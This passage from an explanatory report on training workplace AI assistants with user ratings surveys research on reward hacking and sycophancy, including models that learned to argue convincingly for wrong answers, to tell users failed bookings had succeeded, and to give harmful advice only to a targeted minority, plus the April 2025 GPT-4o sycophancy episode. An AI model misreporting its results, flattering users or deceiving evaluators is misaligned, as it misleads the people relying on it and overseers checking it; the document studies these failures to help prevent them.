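| A reader of reactions that often took thanks for approval | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three | Not tested |
| A more cautious reader of reactions | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9 to 22 in those four runs on day 60 |

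The true outcome would be the ideal training signal, but no deployed system has it. The readers were separate small models that scored the shopper's reaction. They were given the request and the reaction, but not the purchase. In one case the model bought nothing, and the shopper wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The less cautious reader gave this reaction the top score, so the model learned to imitate a failure. Three of the five runs with this reader collapsed on the first night, after one to three such examples.

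The cautious reader scored only clear verdicts on the result. It counted 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier reader. Four of its five runs stayed near the ideal for two weeks and then declined, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. These runs got about two lessons a day, compared with at least 20 from the true outcome. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but some earlier runs had held their gains for 14 days with even fewer, so Kongsilp does not settle on a cause.

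In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model changes bookings and orders in a database, but the simulated customer sees only the conversation, not the result. The cautious reader understood the customers' reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it. After 30 days of learning from these reactions, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the model succeeded 2% of the time after learning from reactions and 35% after learning from true outcomes.

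The 80% figure is partly due to how weak these models were. Before training, they completed only about a fifth of the test tasks, so about 80% of conversations picked at random would also have been failures. The customers' thanks were therefore almost useless as a sign of success. If an assistant were already right nine times in ten and thanks were equally uninformative, about 10% of the conversations in which customers gave thanks would be failures, though these would include convincing errors like those Adobe's users overlooked.

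Thanks can also be misleading. When Kongsilp tested the reader on conversations from before training, it accepted 50% of the successful retail conversations and 6% of the failed ones. For airline tasks, it accepted 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures. This reversal may be partly because some airline requests should be refused, and customers have little reason to be grateful for a refusal. Similarly, an employee has little reason to thank the assistant for correctly telling her that she must pay 25 euros of her taxi fare herself.

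Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that runs with more failures always ended lower. This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can only supply more failures. The first night is a fairer test, since all the models started at about the same level. In 20 runs with a reader of reactions, seven models learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended with a score of 3 or less.

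A company's assistant would probably be harder to break than the shop models, which mostly learned to complete a purchase and "collapsed" in the sense that they stopped buying. One bad lesson could make up most of a night's training for them, whereas a company training on hundreds of ratings would dilute it. Larger models may also judge their own work better. Kongsilp designed the shoppers, and the instructions for labelling the cautious reader's training data included an example almost identical to one shopper's message, so the 1.0% error rate may be too low. Simulated users also cannot show how often real employees check a policy or thank an assistant for a wrong answer. The safest conclusion, which hardly depends on the experiment, is that a better reading of users' reactions cannot recover facts that the users never had.

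### When training made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF trains models to exploit what evaluators miss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They also trained a coding model of similar size, rewarding it for passing two simple tests because people tend to check programs that way. Then 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

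After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, but the models were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose in every case:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

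The question-answering model learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests the evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in that study's training code. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and it gave the reward model no passage at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

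Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they put the missing-text problems back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore may not explain all of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the coding model.

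The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does, but workplace ratings can recreate the same conditions. An employee who rates the taxi answer without opening the policy is judging an argument without seeing the passage it is based on. A classifier trained on her rating has the same problem if its input leaves out the retrieved documents. Adding the documents is easy, but it doesn't correct labels from people who never read them. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish users from the annotators in standard RLHF, and they accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

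### Showing the evidence beside the claim

If the sentence with the 60-euro limit appears under the answer, the employee can check the figure in seconds. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of help with 162 people, who each judged 15 AI answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person had either the full article, three retrieved passages, or a language model's explanation of the answer.

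| Measure | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row is approximate, calculated from the two rows above it and the 30% error rate. Overall accuracy was similar, but the types of mistakes were very different. People who read AI explanations accepted nearly every correct answer, but also more than half of the wrong ones. Those who read passages caught most of the wrong answers but rejected about 16% of the correct ones. The full article seemed to work best for answers that combined several facts.

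A company that wants informative ratings should therefore quote the policy and link to the whole document, and not have a model argue that the answer is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers.

Evidence helps only if people read it. Irons and colleagues asked their participants to check answers, and their analysis excluded articles whose supporting evidence participants had barely opened. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which 64% of participants opened both available passages for every claim. People check less in everyday use. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and only 14 said they always verified the answers. Showing the key sentence without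 a click should help, but if that sentence comes from last year's policy, the employee will be surer of the wrong limit.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

A delayed rating lets the user judge the answer by what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a chatbot to advise shoppers on products whose features they could not see. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out that a television lacked the required resolution. A language model supplied all the training ratings. In a separate study, 200 people used one version or the other and rated it on a five-point scale before and after learning the outcome.

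| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on immediate ratings would have found the two versions about equally good. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues similarly found that labels about an answer's sources or the chatbot's confidence slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

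For the taxi question, a company could ask for a second rating when the finance department settles the claim. It could also use the department's decision directly, which avoids relying on the few people who respond. Somebody would still have to record why a claim failed, because it can fail for reasons that are not the assistant's mistake, such as a missing receipt.

However, outcomes like these tend to reveal only one kind of error. Suppose that 20 of 200 taxi answers are wrong, and that ten overstate what employees can claim and ten wrongly refuse. The finance department will probably catch the overstatements, but employees who were wrongly refused will file no claims. A model trained on these outcomes could learn to refuse because wrong refusals go undetected, much as Keeta's model learned to hand over every customer. Liang and colleagues' study had the same gap, since people who decided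 not to buy learned nothing new before their second rating.

### Having experts check a sample

Experts can find wrong refusals because they don't need the answer to contain a claim they can check. They also seem less impressed by citations than ordinary users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers, who could open the cited sources, preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. In a smaller set of 169 choices, annotators with doctoral-level expertise also penalised citations that did not match the reference list. The comparison with Search Arena is loose because the people and the questions were different.

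Experts don't know everything about the user's situation either. On 100 Search Arena questions, three experts agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. Miroyan and colleagues do not treat either side as correct, since only the user knows what she meant. Experts at a company should therefore judge whether an answer fits the current policy and the facts in the question, and leave matters of taste to the user.

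Their judgements can also show which topics have trustworthy ratings:

odds that a liked answer is right = odds that any answer is right · (share of right answers liked / share of wrong answers liked)

Suppose that 80% of an assistant's answers are right, which is odds of 4 to 1. If users react as τ²-bench's retail customers did, the odds for a liked answer are 4 · 0.50 / 0.06, or about 33 to 1, so 97% of liked answers are right. If users react like the airline customers, the odds are 4 · 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.8 to 1, and only 44% are right. Training on those likes would be worse than training on answers picked at random. (The reader accepted only 34 conversations in that test, so the percentages are rough.)

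A company can test this by having experts check two sets of answers for correctness on each topic: a sample of liked answers and a random sample of all answers. If the liked answers are right no more often than those in the random sample, the company should not use a thumbs-up on that topic as evidence that an answer is right.

Replacing the experts with a language model is risky. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested a language-model judge on pairs of revisions in which only one corrected a planted error. The judge chose the corrected revision 81% of the time when a small model had written both, but 55% of the time when a large model had. A judge that can read the current policy should do better, and comparing its choices with the experts' sample would show whether it does.

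### Asking about correctness and style separately

A company could ask users separately whether an answer was right and how it was written, but this alone is unlikely to fix the problem. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators only about correctness and, on the reading questions, paid them twice as much for a right judgement, but the evaluators still accepted most of the wrong answers after RLHF. Warren and colleagues asked people directly how accurate a response seemed, and the confidence labels affected those ratings too. Wen and colleagues note that more detailed feedback might work better, but they did not test it.

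Separate questions can still keep praise for tone out of the correctness data. Every user can say whether an answer was clear. The correctness question should be about something the user can observe, such as "Did these steps work?" for a network fault or "Does the quoted policy support this answer?" for a taxi claim. It also needs an "I can't tell" option, and the company should treat answers rated that way as unlabelled in training. When Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model on true correctness alone, its less persuasive arguments often led evaluators to choose "unsure". Users will say they are unsure if they have that option, but a persuasive wrong answer can remove their doubt.

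## What does a model learn when approval is the reward?

Training on ratings reinforces whatever earns approval, including answers that users like by mistake, so a thumbs-up on a wrong answer is riskier to train on than to log. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, and Cursor's coding model learned to ask questions instead of editing, although neither company meant to reward these habits.

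### More reward, then worse answers

Training on an imperfect score usually helps at first. Suppose the assistant often replies, "Please consult the travel policy." Users dislike this, so a reward model trained on their ratings scores direct answers higher, and the assistant starts to state the spending limit. Its score and its usefulness both rise. Once nearly every answer is clear and direct, the easiest way left to raise the score may be to leave out bad news, such as the 25 euros the employee must pay herself. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

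Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one, whose score counted as true quality. They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The gain in true quality, R, followed these formulas:

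R = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n

R = d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon the reward model's errors offset that rise. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, best-of-n quality is 1 point above the starting model at d = 2, 0.75 above it at d = 3 and equal to it at d = 4. The smaller reward model's score rises throughout.

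Simple random errors would not cause this decline. If a score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread as quality, an answer scoring 2 points above average would be 1 point better on average, and a higher score would still mean a better answer. Gao and colleagues concluded that other kinds of error must be involved. The taxi example includes one such error, because the reward model errs in the same direction whenever an answer omits bad news.

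Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but above that, more data helped. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, while training four times on the same data made no difference. NVIDIA had only 1,224 ratings, though reward models built on today's language models may need less data than those built on GPT-3.

In 2026 a theory of how the amount of data limits the gain followed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in an idealised model the gain in true quality is at most

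σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that training allows, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ is the spread of true quality among answers. Because of the logarithm, extra data raises this ceiling slowly. Going from 1,224 comparisons to 12,240 raises it by 14% if p is 1 and by 30% if p is 0.01. Allowing more divergence than the data supports raises it not at all, and invites over-optimisation.

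Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The best gain they could reach closely followed the square root of the logarithm, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact formula matters less than the slow growth. They selected among stored answers rather than training a policy, so a company can't get a safe value of K from their results. Gao and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

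A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models to judge short stories. On a fixed test, judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with a reference judge more often than judges that answered at once. But the quick judges trained policies that reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One policy trained by a reasoning judge reached an Elo rating (a score calculated from pairwise contests) of 803 and then fell to 501, while its counterpart trained by a quick judge reached 961.

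These results are less certain than they appear because the reference judge was a model trained on Reddit votes, the two kinds of judge differed in their training as well as their format, and a follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. They are still a reason for a company to have experts check the policy's own answers periodically during training and to keep the best saved version, which may not be the last.

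### When the reward favours agreement

One systematic error concerns users who are wrong. Suppose an employee writes, "I can claim the whole 85 euros, right?" The starting model wrongly agrees 20% of the time and corrects her 80% of the time. If the reward model gives agreement 1 point and correction 0, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives

share of answers that agree = 0.2 · e^(1/β) / (0.2 · e^(1/β) + 0.8)

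where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β at 1, agreement rises from 20% to 40%. With β at 0.5 it reaches 65%, and with β at 0.1 the model practically always agrees. A starting model that agreed only once in 1,000 times would still do so less than 1% of the time at 0.5, but 96% of the time at 0.1.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out this mechanism in general and measured how often it applies. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting replies by best-of-n increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, so stronger optimisation makes a model more honest where the reward favours correction.

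Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because she may share the answer's misconception. They did not test this. If they are right, it affects nearly every rating given in the chat interface, since employees normally rate the answers to their own questions.

Evidence from Meta suggests that people reward agreement less than this account might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user:

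| Who chose between the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in the role of users (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Real users (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But the real users, who most resemble an assistant's raters, also rewarded agreement where it was less appropriate. When somebody made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim on Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. The preference on Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points to 16.3 when the stakes were high. Bhattacharjee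 and colleagues did not train models on these labels, so their figures measure the preference in the data but not how much of it a model would learn.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training shortly before the best-known failure of this kind. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

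OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

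OpenAI therefore named the thumbs data as one of several contributors. It didn't say how much weight the new reward had or give results for a model trained without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure the thumbs data caused. The company still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes can combine to produce behaviour that none of them produces alone. Suppose the primary reward gives correcting a user 1 point more than agreeing with her, while a thumbs reward gives agreeing 0.6 more and another change gives it 0.5 more. Correcting her still scores higher by 0.4 or 0.5 if only one change is made, but agreeing scores higher by 0.1 if both are. A company that tests its changes one at a time should therefore also test the final combination.

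When OpenAI tested the combination, the automatic evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

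The A/B test measured the same approval that the new reward encouraged, so it could hardly have exposed the problem. OpenAI needed a full release and a weekend to see what was wrong, even with ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. A workplace assistant has far fewer users who might reveal such a problem.

### Failed bookings that the model reported as successes

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that produced behaviour harder to notice in a transcript than flattery. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the reactions of simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model. They used KTO, a method that learns from single good or bad ratings. After each round of training, the new version talked to the users again and received new ratings.

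The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

- **Therapy talk:** users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage it.
- **Advice on actions:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Political questions:** the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views.
- **Booking:** users asked for a flight or something similar, and the booking tool returned an error.

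The booking setting is the closest to a workplace assistant. Users could not see the booking tool's error, and they tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned one and well if it said the booking had succeeded. The model therefore learned to report success. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had failed. An assistant that files expense claims could learn the same thing, because users would give "Your claim has been submitted" a thumbs-up whether or not the expense system had accepted the claim.

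These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had behaved well in nearly all cases. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too. When the researchers let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A company that checks its assistant's reasoning for bad intentions could therefore miss them.

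In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied the share of users who rewarded harmful answers. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to give those users harmful answers while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It could tell the groups apart by clues in the users' descriptions and earlier messages. A company that looked only at average quality would see almost no change. The 2% figure doesn't apply to booking, where none of the users could see the error.

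The study is open to criticism because no real people took part. A small language model simulated the users' ratings, and its prompts made some of the preferences extreme. Williams and colleagues accept that the ratings do not represent real users in every setting, and they call the action-advice setting unrealistic. But they argue that the ratings are plausible for some minority of people, and that the 2% result shows a minority is enough. They add that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and perhaps unethical.

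They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, but this support is weaker now that other researchers have found serious faults in the study's training code. The argument from minorities is better, but it depends on whether the model can recognise the minority. The criticism is weakest in the booking setting, because a real employee can't see a hidden error message either. She would eventually discover that she has no ticket, but her thumbs-up would already be in the training data.

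### Are questions at work less risky?

Some evidence suggests that flattery is less common at work. In April 2026 Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships, and Willison (2026) quotes 38% for spirituality from the same study. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so the rate across all other topics was about 7%. Professional and career questions made up 26% and were not among the topics singled out for high rates. These figures come from an automatic classifier and cover only one company's models, and career advice differs from questions a workplace assistant might get, such as one about taxi fares.

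Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with or without other text in front. A long technical conversation before the message lowered the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.5 percentage points. A short profile of the user raised it by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and described a whole personality. But a workplace assistant mostly needs an employee's country and employment status, so it would be sensible to give it only those.

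Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages whose writers seemed open to it. An employee annoyed about a rejected claim probably belongs to the first group.

A workplace assistant thus seems less likely to praise its users too much. But its users have money at stake, they often can't check the answer, and they may not see whether an action succeeded. Anthropic's figures don't cover these risks, and the booking experiment suggests they are the ones to worry about.

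### Limits on the approval reward

The simplest safeguard is to give user ratings a small weight. Meta's results support this, since a weight of 0.1 reduced helpfulness much less than 0.3 did. But a small weight protects an answer's accuracy only where another reward opposes approval. Suppose the accuracy reward gives the same score to "Yes, you can claim the taxi" and "You can claim 60 euros and must pay the rest yourself", because neither contains a false figure. Only the approval reward then distinguishes them. With a weight of 0.1 and β at 0.02, one extra point of approval multiplies the pleasing answer's odds by e^(0.1 / 0.02), or about 150, at the exact optimum.

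The KL penalty slows this down but doesn't change the direction. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, true quality was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still worthwhile, especially with few ratings, but a company needs expert checks to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising.

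Separate rewards for accuracy and safety address the cause more directly. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting whether users would leave a heart sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely leave a heart on a refusal. Removing such examples from its training data with a simple safety classifier hardly helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the penalty. For a workplace assistant, an accuracy reward could compare each answer with the current policy and deduct points for omitted conditions as well as wrong figures.

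### Rewards for correction and honesty

A company can also penalise sycophancy directly. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with mistaken users. In the example of the 85-euro claim, this penalty is 1 point, which cancels the advantage that agreement had and keeps the share of agreeing answers at 20%. The penalty must apply only when the user is wrong, because otherwise the model would learn to contradict users who are right. Reward models already have some trouble with this. *One Bias After Another* reports that even the best ones tested in 2026 did not always favour agreement with a user who had the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, and they warn that a model could exploit errors in the program that detects agreement.

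*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested a separate sycophancy penalty on models that had to assess a text after the user said that he liked or disliked it. The penalty reduced the influence of the user's opinion on all three models in the study. They had trained only on poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments. The user's opinion still had some effect, partly because the grader was imprecise.

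OpenAI took a similar approach after the failure of April 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes grading answers for sycophancy and using the grade as a training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The drop in live use is encouraging, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the reward may not explain all of it.

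The same document describes a remedy for the booking problem. During training, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not finish the task. In a browsing test with broken tools, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3. A company whose assistant takes actions could do the same on a small scale. It could also check every claim of success against the tool's log before adding a thumbs-up to the training data, and show the employee a confirmation number from the expense system rather than the model.

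Williams and colleagues mixed public safety datasets into each round of training, up to 75% of the total, but harmful behaviour hardly decreased. The models did score better on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests might have believed the problem was solved.

### Judges as filters

A company could ask a language model to remove bad examples before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of this with GPT-4o-mini, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that turned every rejected example into a negative example. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter let these examples through because such doubts look harmless. A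 workplace assistant could similarly learn to tell employees that small claims are hardly worth the paperwork.

The instructions for a judge can also add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, yet one set of criteria included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with criteria favouring each of 20 such values, and then with criteria favouring the opposite of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of criteria and 36.9% with the second. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

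These 20 values were chosen because they were expected to cause trouble. 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The average effect was small, but it was still growing when training ended. An employer who wants a "supportive" assistant should define the word in the judge's instructions and state that a correct refusal of an expense claim counts as support.

### Tests that can stop a release

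After April 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold a model back over such problems even if its A/B tests look good. General-purpose tests may not be enough. When Williams and colleagues ran their harmful models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the scores often barely changed. The scores did not change at all for the therapy model trained with 2% of users rewarding harm. The researchers recommend inspecting answers to prompts like those used in training, where the bad habits appear.

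To test whether a workplace assistant gives in to users' mistaken beliefs, experts could take questions from its own log and write each in three forms: neutral, with a mistaken belief ("The limit is 80 euros, isn't it?") and with a correct one. Suppose the old version answers 180 of 200 questions correctly in the neutral form and 170 when they include a mistaken belief, while the new version answers 184 and 150. An ordinary accuracy test, which uses only the neutral form, would favour releasing the new version because it scores slightly higher. But the number of correct answers lost when the user states a mistaken belief has grown from 10 to 34.

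The correct beliefs test for the opposite fault, such as disputing a correct expense claim, which is no more use to the employee than approving a wrong one. Before it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the model was much less sycophantic than the previous version but gave slightly more answers that were too discouraging or dismissive.

If the assistant can take actions, the test should include actions that fail, and a program should compare what the assistant tells the user with the tool's log. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, language-model judges were good at spotting open encouragement of harm but sometimes missed the subtler behaviour in the booking setting. The company should also set the pass marks before it sees any approval figures. OpenAI knew about its testers' doubts but released the model because users liked it.

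## Whose preferences should the assistant follow?

An approval rate averages over employees, who can want different things from the same answer. Suppose a firm's assistant can answer a question about contract terms in two sentences or in a page that lists every exception. Half of its users are sales staff and half are lawyers. The short answer appeals to 80% of the sales staff but only 10% of the lawyers, and sales staff give nine tenths of the ratings. The short answer then gets 73% approval in the ratings (0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.1), although it appeals to only 45% of users (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.1).

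Training exaggerates the difference. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the 73% preference scores the short answer about 1 point higher. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the strength of the KL penalty, β, is 0.1, the best policy gives the short answer almost always. Nine in ten lawyers would then almost always get the answer they like less.

This is selection bias between groups, and the company could remove it by getting everyone to rate. The groups would still disagree. The long answer would win by 55% to 45%, and the best policy would give it to everyone, including sales staff, 88% of the time.

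### When the reward model doesn't know who is rating

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's job. They proved that, given enough comparisons, a standard reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

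B(a) = average of P(a beats b) over the other answers b

Here P(a beats b) is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b. With two answers, the rule picks the one that most raters prefer. With three, it can pick one that no group strongly wants. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who value short, medium and long summaries differently:

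| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The last row follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. The medium summary has the lowest average value but wins slightly more comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring compromise answers over polarising ones. A compromise on tone may suit everyone, but a half-page contract answer could be too long for sales staff and still omit the exception a lawyer needs.

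The winner also depends on which answers people compared. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third answer's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%, and this alone reverses the order of the other two. A company's log contains the kinds of answers its old assistant tended to write, so that mix can influence the result even with unlimited ratings.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. A workplace assistant could face the same problem with a sentence about visas in its travel answers. Suppose the sentence annoys 80% of employees, a loss of 1 point each, and saves the other 20% trouble worth 10 points each. The average gain is 1.2 points per employee, but four in five employees prefer the answer without the sentence,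 so training would remove it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are. Numerical scores make this possible in principle, because a model that predicts them by least squares learns their average. This is an argument for star ratings over thumbs, provided that employees use the scale the same way and the people who need visas also give ratings.

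Knowing something about the raters also helps. Shirali and colleagues found that a second rating from the same person allows a partial correction of DPO. Their full correction needs a label from every type of user on the same pair of answers, and it uses only the pairs on which they all agree. If one salesperson and one lawyer judged each pair of contract answers, both would choose the short answer in 8% of pairs and the long one in 18%, and the company would have to discard the other 74%.

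It is less clear how much harm the standard methods do in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) shows that RLHF and DPO may fail to satisfy diverse users even on average, and that Nash learning from human feedback has a better worst case. These are mathematical limits, and ordinary workplace ratings may be far from them.

A company can check whether hidden context matters in its own data. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, the reward model predicts a mean and a spread for each answer instead of a single score. They then calculate:

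r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average squared spread)

An r² near 1 suggests that the answers themselves explain most of the differences in how people value them, while a low r² suggests that raters apply different standards. In a public dataset, r² was 0.89 when all the raters judged helpfulness, 0.77 when they all judged harmlessness, and 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two. To find the missing factor, somebody would have to read the answers with the widest spread and work out who disagrees about them.

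### Four ways to handle disagreement

In the contract example, a company could respond in several ways. The last column assumes that the assistant always gives the answer it was trained or configured to give.

| Method | Data it needs | Users who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | Ratings only | 45% |
| Balanced weights | Each rater's role, and the size of each group | 55% |
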